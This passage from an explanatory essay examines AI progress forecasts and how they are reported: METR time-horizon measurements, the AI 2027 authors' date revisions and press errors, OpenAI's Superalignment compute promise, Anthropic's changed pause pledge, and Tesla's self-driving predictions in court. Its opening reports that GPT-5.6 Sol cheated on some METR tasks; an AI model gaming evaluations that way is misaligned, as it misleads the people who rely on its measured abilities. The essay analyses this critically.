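Three weeks after Anthropic's post, METR (2026) published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had cheated on some tasks, and its horizon depended on how METR counted those attempts. Counting them as failures, as METR usually does, gave 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Discarding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270. The four-month trend predicted 24 hours for June 2026 and doesn't reach 270 until August 2027. The model could therefore be behind the trend or more than a year ahead of it, depending on the counting rule, and METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust.

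METR has since added much longer tasks. On 20 November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models remain weaker where success requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anthropic's condition seems to have held so far for work that a computer can check, which is also the work companies can most easily train models on by rewarding success.

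METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled suggests that the trend could also break by speeding up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much" (quoted in Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). Halving the four-month doubling time on this evidence would be a mistake, because that figure may already include part of the speed-up.

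For work inside companies, the best comparison comes from OpenAI's success rates on real research tasks. A METR-style curve fitted to the rates for tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2026 and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled every five months, close to the rate in Anthropic's projection. But starting from METR's 12-hour horizon and doubling every four months predicted 48 hours for October, about 22 times the horizon on OpenAI's tasks. Naam, who uses data from Google as well as OpenAI, also concludes that extrapolations of METR's horizons greatly overestimate how long a real research task AI can complete.

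If OpenAI's 50% horizon kept doubling every five months, it would reach about 15 hours, or two working days, in December 2027, and would not reach two working weeks until around the end of 2028. This estimate is rough because it is based on two groups of tasks at two dates, and OpenAI's researchers may have changed which jobs they give to agents.

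## How the press reported AI 2027 and how its authors corrected it

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit group of independent forecasters, published a list of the mistakes that reporters had made about the dates in its forecasts. It named the outlets, described each error and put its old and new forecasts side by side. None of the companies in the previous sections appears to have published such a list about its own dates.

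The dates came from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published that April. It describes, month by month, a fictional company called OpenBrain whose AI agents take over its research. During 2027 the agents go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task. Readers then choose between two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race". The authors called the scenario their best guess, but also "one of many possible futures". The scenario reached a large audience, including US Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

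Eli Lifland, a co-author with a strong record in forecasting competitions, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. They started in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027. He moved it to 2028 two months before publication, but the title kept 2027, which the authors still considered the single most likely year. Another co-author, Scott Alexander, introduced the scenario on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Introducing AI 2027*, with the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

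### The most likely year and the median

A forecaster can consistently name 2027 as the most likely year and 2029 as the median, as in this invented forecast for AGI:

| Year | Chance of arrival | Total chance so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 12% | 57% |
| 2030 | 8% | 65% |
| 2031–2040 | 20% | 85% |
| After 2040, or never | 15% | 100% |

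This forecaster considers 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but her cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2029. She thinks there is a 70% chance that AGI will not exist by the end of 2027. If she gives one reporter her most likely year and another her median, and a third reporter compares the two, she will seem to have pushed her forecast back two years even though she hasn't changed her mind.

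The two figures often differ in AI forecasts because a milestone can't arrive earlier than today but could take many decades. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding at a leading AI company by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. His 50% date is five years after his 10% date but more than fifty years before his 90% date.

Forecasters who use a mathematical model can also report the date it gives when they set every input to its median, but that date can differ from the median of the model's results. Suppose a project has two independent stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each stage is one year, so with median inputs the model gives two years for the project. But both stages take one year in only 36% of cases. In the other 64%, the project takes at least eleven years,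 and its median is eleven years.

### A delay of three years, or seven

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published at the end of December, introduced a new model of AI progress that put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. With Lifland's median inputs, the previous model had given January 2027 or September 2028, depending on how it extrapolated the growth of METR's time horizons, while the new one gave December 2031.

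The authors wrote that improving the model had changed their views more than new evidence about AI had. In the five-year comparison, about two years of the change came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, partly because the authors found a bug in the old model. Expecting slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and counting the computing power that experiments need added about another. The remaining year came from updated estimates of the inputs.

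Many reporters presented the announcement as news about AI itself, or about the fate of humanity. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". A forecaster who names a later date has only changed an opinion, unlike a company that delays a launch. The trade press repeated the story within days. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) called the forecast a deadline, and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the authors as "backpedaling". Capacity's *Former OpenAI researcher pushes back AGI timeline*, which cited "reporting from multiple outlets", called 2027 the scenario's "central estimate", which most readers would take to mean the median.

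The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* shows how the dates became confused. The article correctly gives 2027 as the authors' most likely year for automated coding. It then compares 2027 with "the 2030s" for coding and 2034 for superintelligence, and describes the change as "about a three-year delay". But in the scenario superintelligence also arrives in 2027, so a reader who subtracts 2027 from 2034 gets a delay of seven years.

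The three-year figure probably came from the forecasters themselves. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a version of the announcement on the forum LessWrong, elifland, bhalstead and colleagues (2025) wrote that the new model's timeline to full coding automation was "about 3 years longer" than the old model's. The Independent applied this difference between two models to the whole process and put it next to dates that were not comparable.

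The article also quotes a post in which Kokotajlo wrote that the group's timelines were already "longer than 2027" when AI 2027 was published and had since lengthened slightly. This contradicts the comparison with 2027, since by his account the group started from a later date. The Independent presents the quotation as his explanation of the December revision, but he posted it in November.

The "expert" in the headline, Oxford researcher Fazl Barez, did not write AI 2027. He told the newspaper that he did not agree with the scenario's timeline, and that AI could be the last technology humanity builds *if* nobody works out how to make it safe. The headline leaves out that condition and adds "expert warns in 'doom timeline'", so a reader would think he had helped write the forecast.

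### The correction

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists stories in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror and attributes two of the errors to the Washington Post.

The authors' first complaint was that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied they had been confident that AGI or a similar milestone would arrive in 2027. Inc's headline even claimed that an expert had "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", but in the story AI wipes out humanity around 2030, and only in one of the two endings. Kokotajlo's forecast in December 2025 was much less certain than the headlines. He gave about a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

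The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror also compared the old most likely year with the new model's result for median inputs. The Washington Post compared 2027 with Kokotajlo's new personal medians as well. Either comparison would show a delay even if the forecasters had not changed their minds, as in the invented example.

The model's website initially displayed dates based on Lifland's inputs, and the same four outlets presented them as Kokotajlo's forecast. Lifland's own median for automated coding was then early 2032, while Kokotajlo's was late 2029. The outlets therefore reported that Kokotajlo expected AI to automate coding in the 2030s, although he thought it more likely than not to happen before then.

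For a fair comparison, the authors gave their personal medians at both dates for AGI, which they defined as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. The authors treat a bare year as its midpoint, so the changes are about two and a half and three and a half years. The Independent's three-year figure was therefore about right, but neither man's median was 2027 when the scenario came out.

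The correction also gives Kokotajlo's medians back to 2018 and Lifland's back to 2021. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2035 in mid-2024 and 2031 in April 2025, so the "delay" only returned him to his mid-2024 median. The older entries are less reliable than those for April 2025 and January 2026. The authors inferred Kokotajlo's 2018 median of 2070 from his 30% estimate for 2040, and his entry for November 2020 is a date for "the point of no return", which need not be the arrival of AGI.

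### What the authors did to invite the errors

AI 2027 gave reporters some reason to misread it. It has a single year in its title, begins with "We predict" and gives "predictive accuracy" as its goal. It describes the progress in its 2027 chapters as "roughly our median guess", adding that progress could be up to about five times slower or faster. That guess is about how fast AI would improve once it could do most of an engineer's job, but a hurried reader could easily take it for a median date. On 22 November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". They added it before the January stories, but more than seven months after publishing the scenario.

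They conceded that comparing the right figures was "tricky since we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". They also changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings by default, although it had always stated that the dates were based on Lifland's. Their list omits another source of confusion, which is that the December announcement refers to a three-to-five-year shift in "our median" when those figures compare the two models' predictions. Lifland's own forecast was different from the old model's. He thought a superhuman coder would arrive in 2030, while the model gave December 2028.

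I think the reporters are still mainly responsible for the claim of confidence, because the foreword and Kokotajlo's own post contradicted it. The mixture of statistics is largely the authors' fault, because a reporter can't compare two medians if one is hard to find.

An editor can also correct a story after publication, but The Independent's article had no correction note on 29 January 2026, though one could have been added later. The forecasters' post doesn't mention any outlet amending its story. The forecasters published the correction on their own blog and linked to it from the December announcement, where people who already followed their work would find it. Someone who had read Capacity's version, which was based on other outlets' stories, had no obvious way to find it. A later section covers experiments on how well corrections work when readers do see them.

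### Earlier dates in April and August

Three months after the new model, the group reversed direction and moved its dates earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier, to the approximate dates in the last column.

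| Median | April 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | no figure | late 2029 | mid-2028 |
| Lifland, Automated Coder | no figure | early 2032 | mid-2030 |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | 2028 | end of 2030 | about mid-2029 |
| Lifland, AGI | 2031 | start of 2035 | about mid-2033 |

The Automated Coder rows have no figure for April 2025 because the group was then forecasting a somewhat more demanding milestone, the superhuman coder. Lifland's forecast of 2030 was for that milestone, so it doesn't belong in the same row as his forecast of early 2032.

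The forecasts changed mainly because new models had kept to the faster trend in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Tripling the horizon takes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at his new rate, so on a simple extrapolation about a third of his eighteen-month change came from his judgment about what the milestone requires.

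This update seems to have received much less coverage than the "delay". The reports that are easy to find come from small websites. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) compares the right figures, but calls them a timeline for when "AI replaces coders", although the milestone concerns only engineers at a leading AI company. In *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding*, an article labelled as AI-generated, Smith also gives the correct size of the change, but mistakes "Daniel's Automated Coder (AC) median" for the milestone's name. Both sites could compare medians with medians because this time the forecasters had given the old and new medians in the same sentence.

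January's headlines reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his AGI forecast, but by April he had reversed more than half of that delay. His median was then only about a year later than it had been when he published the scenario.

On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the group's timelines had become "slightly shorter". They added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers, which assumes that the excess (the speed-up minus one) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of around May 2028. Starting instead from a speed-up of 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound,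 gives spring 2030.

The group also estimated that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, up from about 65% in April. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the authors had dropped some older predictions from the calculation. They judged the early 2026 chapter, about coding automation, a success, and most of the mid-2026 chapter, in which China's government consolidates the country's AI research, a miss.

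The August forecasts are harder to compare with the earlier ones because they have a new condition. They now state when AI would reach each milestone if development went as fast as technically feasible. The group's earlier supporting documents had implied an allowance for slowdowns from other causes, such as government intervention, though some authors had explicitly assumed there would be none. A deliberate slowdown would therefore leave the new forecasts untested, and readers who want to know when AGI is likely to arrive in practice have to make their own estimate of any slowdown.

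In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040. Axios reported it as a proposal, and Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, also note that the plan is "not a prediction". It would be a mistake to report that the group had moved its date back thirteen years, from 2027 to 2040, because 2027 was a most likely year and 2040 is part of a policy proposal.

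## OpenAI's Superalignment goal and Anthropic's pledge to pause

Forecasters can move their dates whenever the evidence changes, as the AI Futures Project did, but a company that changes a promise also has to answer to the people who relied on it. OpenAI and Anthropic each made a well-known promise about safety and later described it in different words. People still disagree about whether either company broke its promise.

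### A goal and a promise in one announcement

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Alignment means making AI systems follow human intent, and the team's task was to work out how to do this for superintelligence, AI much smarter than people.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", which meant by July 2027. OpenAI called this goal "incredibly ambitious" and added that "we're not guaranteed to succeed". It also promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. "Compute" is computing power, which for an AI company is mostly time on GPUs.

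OpenAI attached the caveat about success only to the goal. It stated the 20% compute commitment without a "may" or "we hope", and it controls how its own chips are allocated.

The goal can't fail until July 2027, because the breakthrough could in principle come in the last month. OpenAI gave a rough test in a footnote, where it wrote that solving the problem includes convincing "the machine learning and safety community" that it has been solved. OpenAI didn't specify how many researchers that means, but people outside the company would judge the result, unlike with the intern goal. The promise of computing power is easier to check early, because a company allocates it continually. Someone who asks after a year how much the team has received should get an answer.

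### What the team received

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the ten-month-old team and moved its roughly 25 members to other work. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI would merge the team into its broader research efforts. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that about six people who knew the Superalignment team's work all said the team never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its share from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra GPUs. Most of the sources said the team's problems got worse after Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023, but one said it had been short of computing power from the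 start.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. But the sources agreed on the main point, and Leike supported them under his own name, so the team very probably did not get its 20%. It is less clear whether OpenAI broke its promise, because one source said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. The first three rows of this table show the three possible readings that source offered. The table's figures are illustrative, based on the assumption that OpenAI had secured 1,000 GPUs by July 2023 and that its total then doubled every year.

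| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total (GPU-years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the July 2023 total, every year | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| 5% of the July 2023 total, every year | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| 2% for three years, then the rest | 20 | 20 | 20 | 140 | 200 |
| 20% of everything OpenAI has each year | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,000 |

The last row is a misreading of OpenAI's sentence, because "secured to date" fixes the total in July 2023, but it is probably what many people understood. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as writing that "20% of compute is not a small amount", which omits the "secured to date" limit. The South China Morning Post dropped "to date" and wrote of the computing power that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", as if future purchases counted.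 In the invented example, the last row is fifteen times as large as the second or third.

The phrase "over the next four years" caused a different problem, because it let OpenAI postpone providing almost all of the compute. In the third row, the team is owed only 20 GPUs in its first year, so a shortage in May 2024 would prove little. But a promise that falls due mainly in the fourth year helps a team only if the team still exists then. Once OpenAI disbanded the team, it could no longer keep the promise to that team under any reading. Whether it can still keep the promise at all depends on which other people's work counts toward it.

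### OpenAI's reply

In July 2024 five US senators, including Brian Schatz, wrote to OpenAI about the promise. In the letter, published by Schatz's office, they asked what steps the company was taking to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to AI safety research or, if it was not doing so, what the real percentage was. They also omitted the qualifier "secured to date".

According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep the promise. His letter kept the limit to resources OpenAI "had secured", but it replaced "superintelligence alignment" with "AI safety" and said the promise had always covered work across the company. It gave no current percentage. The next day, according to NDTV, Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".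 Read literally, Altman's wording enlarges the promise because it is no longer limited to computing resources secured by July 2023, but it also makes the promise easier to keep because many more kinds of work count.

OpenAI's reply is partly right. The 2023 announcement did say that the company expected "many teams to contribute", so OpenAI had not promised all the computing power to the Superalignment team. But it also described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on misuse and bias. If all safety work counts toward the 20%, OpenAI could have met part of its promise with work it was already doing. A filter that stops ChatGPT from insulting people would count, for example, even though it does not help solve the problem for which OpenAI promised the computing power.

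OpenAI didn't keep its promise to the Superalignment team, and outsiders can't tell whether it is keeping it elsewhere in the company. OpenAI could settle this by July 2027 by publishing how much computing power it has spent on aligning superintelligence since it announced the team, as a share of what it had secured at the time of the announcement.

As of December 2026, OpenAI has seven months left to meet the goal. Its September admission about recursive self-improvement makes success by July look unlikely. If OpenAI misses, its caveat will be a fair defence against the charge that it made a false prediction, but not against the charge that it named a goal and then denied chips to the people working on it.

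### Anthropic's two versions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, ties its commitments to what models can do instead of to dates. If a model can do a specified dangerous thing, such as significantly helping someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon, Anthropic must have a specified set of safeguards in place, which it calls an AI Safety Level, or ASL. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote in the original policy that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models advance faster than the safeguards.

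Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from 14 May 2025 to 24 February 2026, describes the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The detailed rules are less strict. If Anthropic lacked the ASL-3 safeguards that a model needed, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed too, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until its security against theft met the standard. Anthropic expected that such restrictions "should rarely be necessary". It had not yet written the safeguards for the next level, ASL-4.

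In its outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI interprets every version of the policy up to 2.2 as committing Anthropic to pause if it couldn't implement adequate safeguards in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment with a narrower one.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic lacks | a "highly capable" model exists or is imminent, and either Anthropic has a clear lead or all its close rivals have strong safety measures |
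| Promise | "we will pause training" | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" |
| End of the pause | the required security is in place | Anthropic has a strong case that the risk is contained or has matched its rivals' safety, or it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Further safeguards | requirements | "not hard commitments but rather public goals" |

"Highly capable" covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The ability to help a novice make a biological weapon no longer triggers a pause by itself, though Anthropic says it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models with that ability.

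The table also shows that neither trigger applies if a rival is about level with Anthropic and careless about safety, so Anthropic has not promised to pause in that case. OpenAI may well be about level now, given how close the two companies' newest models are. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Any company is free to do that, so the clarification adds no commitment that outsiders could hold Anthropic to.

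Most headlines and summaries said that Anthropic had dropped the pledge. This is more accurate than saying it kept the pledge with conditions, but it leaves out the two situations in which Anthropic still promises to wait. Semafor also exaggerated the old policy, writing that Anthropic would stop training unless it "could be certain that AI would be safe". Version 2.2 called for risks at "acceptable levels", a much weaker standard than certainty.

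The last row of the table describes the most interesting change. Anthropic openly reclassified some of its safety plans from commitments to goals. It promised to grade itself on these goals in public, and according to Anthropic, it had achieved two of them as of 2 April: launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report. Launching a project on time is easy, and Anthropic has since replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

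### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' answer

Anthropic (2026) gave these reasons for the rewrite in a post on the day it took effect. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly. Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build, since the research institute RAND described the highest of its security levels for model weights as "currently not possible".

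In the policy itself, Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen". Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" to Business Insider.

Critics were not persuaded. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it has broken its commitments, and that some now consider every AI company's safety commitments worthless. He asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

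The critics' best argument concerns the pledge's purpose. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and it would hurt most when rivals are catching up. According to Semafor, an Anthropic board member defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Odysseus told his sailors to tie him up because he knew he would later want to be let go. Anthropic also wrote in February that it had always expected the later safeguards to be hard to achieve alone, and had hoped that governments would be helping by then.

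Anthropic could have kept the old wording and defined ASL-4 so loosely that it never had to pause, a retreat that outsiders would have found much harder to notice. In its favour, it wrote that it had rejected this option because it would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have been about to have to pause when it abolished the rule, though the timing could suggest that it was. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, it said that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached one of its thresholds, the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher. Under version 2.2, that threshold required ASL-3 security, and Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The threshold also required a written case about the risk of models pursuing their own goals, and Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk on 10 February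 as well.

### How to score a commitment

A commitment should be judged by comparing what the company did with the text in force on the day it had to act. For example, Anthropic's policy required evaluations every three months, and the company finished one round three days late. It disclosed this in October 2024, in a review of its first year under the policy, and extended the interval to six months. The delay made no practical difference, but it was still a breach because the longer interval applies only to later evaluations.

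By the same rule, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause before it came due. There is no public evidence that the conditions for a pause were met at any time between September 2023 and February 2026 and that Anthropic carried on anyway. OpenAI's case is different because Kwon and Altman gave their broader description of the promise only after reports that the team had not received its share. The July 2023 text therefore still applies, and people who relied on it can fairly ignore the later description.

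Companies also need to announce policy changes in advance. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promises to publish each new version "prior to or on its effective date", and version 3.0 itself came out on the day it took effect. A company with such a rule could in principle cancel a pause on the day it was due to begin. Requiring ninety days' notice for any change that weakens a promise would prevent this.

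Since February Anthropic has kept some promises and narrowed others. It promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and the August report came out on the 14th, just within six months of the first if that one appeared with the new policy. It also promised to share the unredacted reports with all staff who have ordinary clearance, so that many people could object if the public version hid too much. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective on 8 July, reduced this requirement to at least 200 employees. Anthropic announced the change before the August report, so it broke no promise, but employees outside that group lost a safeguard the company had offered less than five months earlier.

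Withdrawn promises should therefore count in a company's record, but be listed separately. If a company makes ten promises, keeps six, breaks one and withdraws three before they fall due, it has kept six of the seven that fell due, or 86%, which is a fair measure of its honesty. But someone deciding whether to rely on its next promise should use six out of ten, or 60%, because a withdrawn promise no longer protects anyone.

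Comparing several companies is harder because much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. For a report planned for February 2025, the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, collected material already published by signatories of two voluntary agreements, the White House commitments on AI and an accord on AI in elections from the Munich Security Conference. It then wrote to the companies, including Amazon, asking for a statement on their "progress toward meeting" the commitments. This method can miss companies that keep their promises without publicising it, and it favours those that describe their efforts well. Asking about progress also treats a promise as a goal, since a company can truthfully report progress on a promise it has not kept. A survey should instead ask what the company had done by the promise's due date, and request the records.

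## Tesla's self-driving dates and the rules for company forecasts

Investors who lose money on a company's misleading statement can sue, though the public can do little when a company misses a date or narrows a promise. US securities law therefore has rules for when a failed forecast counts as deception. Courts have applied these rules to Tesla, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, has been naming dates for self-driving cars since 2013.

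### Musk's dates

Tesla sells a package called Full Self-Driving, a name that Graf (2024), in *Tesla Defeats Investor Lawsuit Over Musk’s Autopilot Marketing*, calls a misnomer because the driver has to supervise the system constantly. These are six of Musk's many statements about when that would change:

| Musk's statement | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016: a "goal", about which he felt "pretty good", of a drive from Los Angeles to New York with no touch of the controls | end of 2017 | no such drive |
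| February 2019: Tesla would be "feature complete" on full self-driving, and he was "certain" of it | end of 2019 | missed |
| April 2019: "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis" | end of 2020 | no robotaxi service until June 2025 |
| January 2021: he was "highly confident" that the car would drive more reliably than a human | end of 2021 | missed |
| January 2025: a paid, unsupervised service in Austin | June 2025 | opened on 22 June, with a safety monitor in the car |
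| January 2026: fully autonomous vehicles "in dozens of major cities" | end of 2026 | eight cities in Texas and Florida by November |

When Musk said "for sure" in April 2019, he had already missed at least eight of his earlier dates. He sometimes acknowledged the pattern. In July 2023 he predicted better-than-human driving by the end of the year and added, "I've been wrong in the past, I may be wrong this time". Altman similarly warned that OpenAI might "totally fail".

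The Austin launch is the hardest to score. Tesla met the date, but a monitor sat in the front passenger seat with access to an emergency stop button, so the service was not yet "unsupervised".

### The safe harbour

Shareholders sued Tesla and Musk in February 2023 under Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud. Investors who sue under it must show, among other things, that a statement was false or misleading when the speaker made it, that it mattered to investors, and that the speaker intended to deceive them or was extremely reckless (a state of mind called scienter).

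Congress worried that companies would stop publishing forecasts for fear of lawsuits, so in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 it gave forward-looking statements extra legal protection, known as a "safe harbour". The Act's definition of these statements includes revenue projections and management's plans and objectives for its products, so the safe harbour covers targets as well as forecasts.

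A court first has to decide whether a statement is about the future. Shearman's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of A Putative Securities Class Action* covers an earlier Tesla case, *Wochos v. Tesla*, in which the judges interpreted this category broadly. In 2017 Tesla told investors that it was on track to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year, and it fell far short. The investors argued that "on track" described the state of the factory at the time. In January 2021 the appeals court disagreed, reasoning that anyone who announces a goal implies that it is achievable from the current position, so "on track" only repeats the goal. A concrete claim about existing conditions, such as "we are building 1,000 cars a week", would not have been protected.

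If the statement is forward-looking, the company can defeat the suit in any of three ways:

- It labelled the statement as forward-looking and added "meaningful cautionary statements" that identify important factors that could cause a different result.
- The statement was immaterial, meaning that it was too unimportant to affect a reasonable investor's decision.
- The investor can't prove actual knowledge. For a statement by Musk, this means proving that Musk himself knew it was false or misleading. For a statement by a company, an executive officer who made or approved it must have known.

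The cautions have to be specific. "Actual results may differ" is not enough, but "regulators may refuse permits, and our software still needs a driver to take over" probably is. The company doesn't have to predict what will actually go wrong, so if it warned carefully about regulators and software, it can still be protected when a chip shortage causes the delay.

Any one of the three defences is enough, so a chief executive who knew that a date was impossible could in principle escape an investor's suit if the announcement included meaningful cautions. The federal appeals court for California read the Act this way in 2010. Other judges have been reluctant to call a caution meaningful if it describes a problem that has already happened as only a possibility. The safe harbour applies only to private suits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, can still act.

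Two exclusions from the Act's safe harbour matter for AI companies. The safe harbour covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, which most private companies don't. It also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. The usual argument for excluding these statements is that investors have little history against which to check a newly listed company's forecasts.

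### When an opinion misleads

Musk began many of his predictions with "I think". In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court explained when a statement of opinion can mislead. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later sued over them. The Court held that an honest opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong.

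The Omnicare ruling left investors three arguments against a company's statement of opinion. The speaker may not have held the opinion. The opinion may contain a false fact, as in "I believe our televisions are the sharpest because we use a patented technology", when the company has no patent. Or the speaker may have left out facts about the basis for the opinion that a reasonable investor would need. If Omnicare had called its contracts legal without asking a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice, "we believe" could have misled investors even if its managers sincerely believed it. But a company doesn't have to disclose every fact that points the other way, because investors know that opinions often involve weighing conflicting evidence.

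### How the courts treated Musk's dates

On 30 September 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, dismissed the shareholders' suit. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024) reports that most of the statements fell under the safe harbour, were too general to support a suit, or were not false when Tesla made them. Lawyers call such general statements "puffery", meaning praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. Electrek, a trade site, reported that Musk was celebrating a judge who had agreed with his lawyers that the statements were puffery, but that was only one of the three grounds. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Shareholder Lawsuit Against Tesla, Musk Over Self-Driving Promises* (2024) reports that the judge excused some statements because they addressed future expectations. The forecast of "over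 a million robotaxis" seems too specific to be puffery, since it has a number and a date.

The judge allowed the investors to amend their complaint, but they appealed instead, according to *Tesla Self-Driving Lawsuit Remains Dismissed Following Appeal*. They lost again on 2 December 2025, when three Ninth Circuit judges decided *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc*. The judges sorted the statements into three groups.

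The investors took the safety statements to mean that Tesla's technology drove more safely than people. The judges took them to mean that a driver using the technology was safer than a driver without it, because Tesla had told customers that the technology needed "a fully attentive driver".

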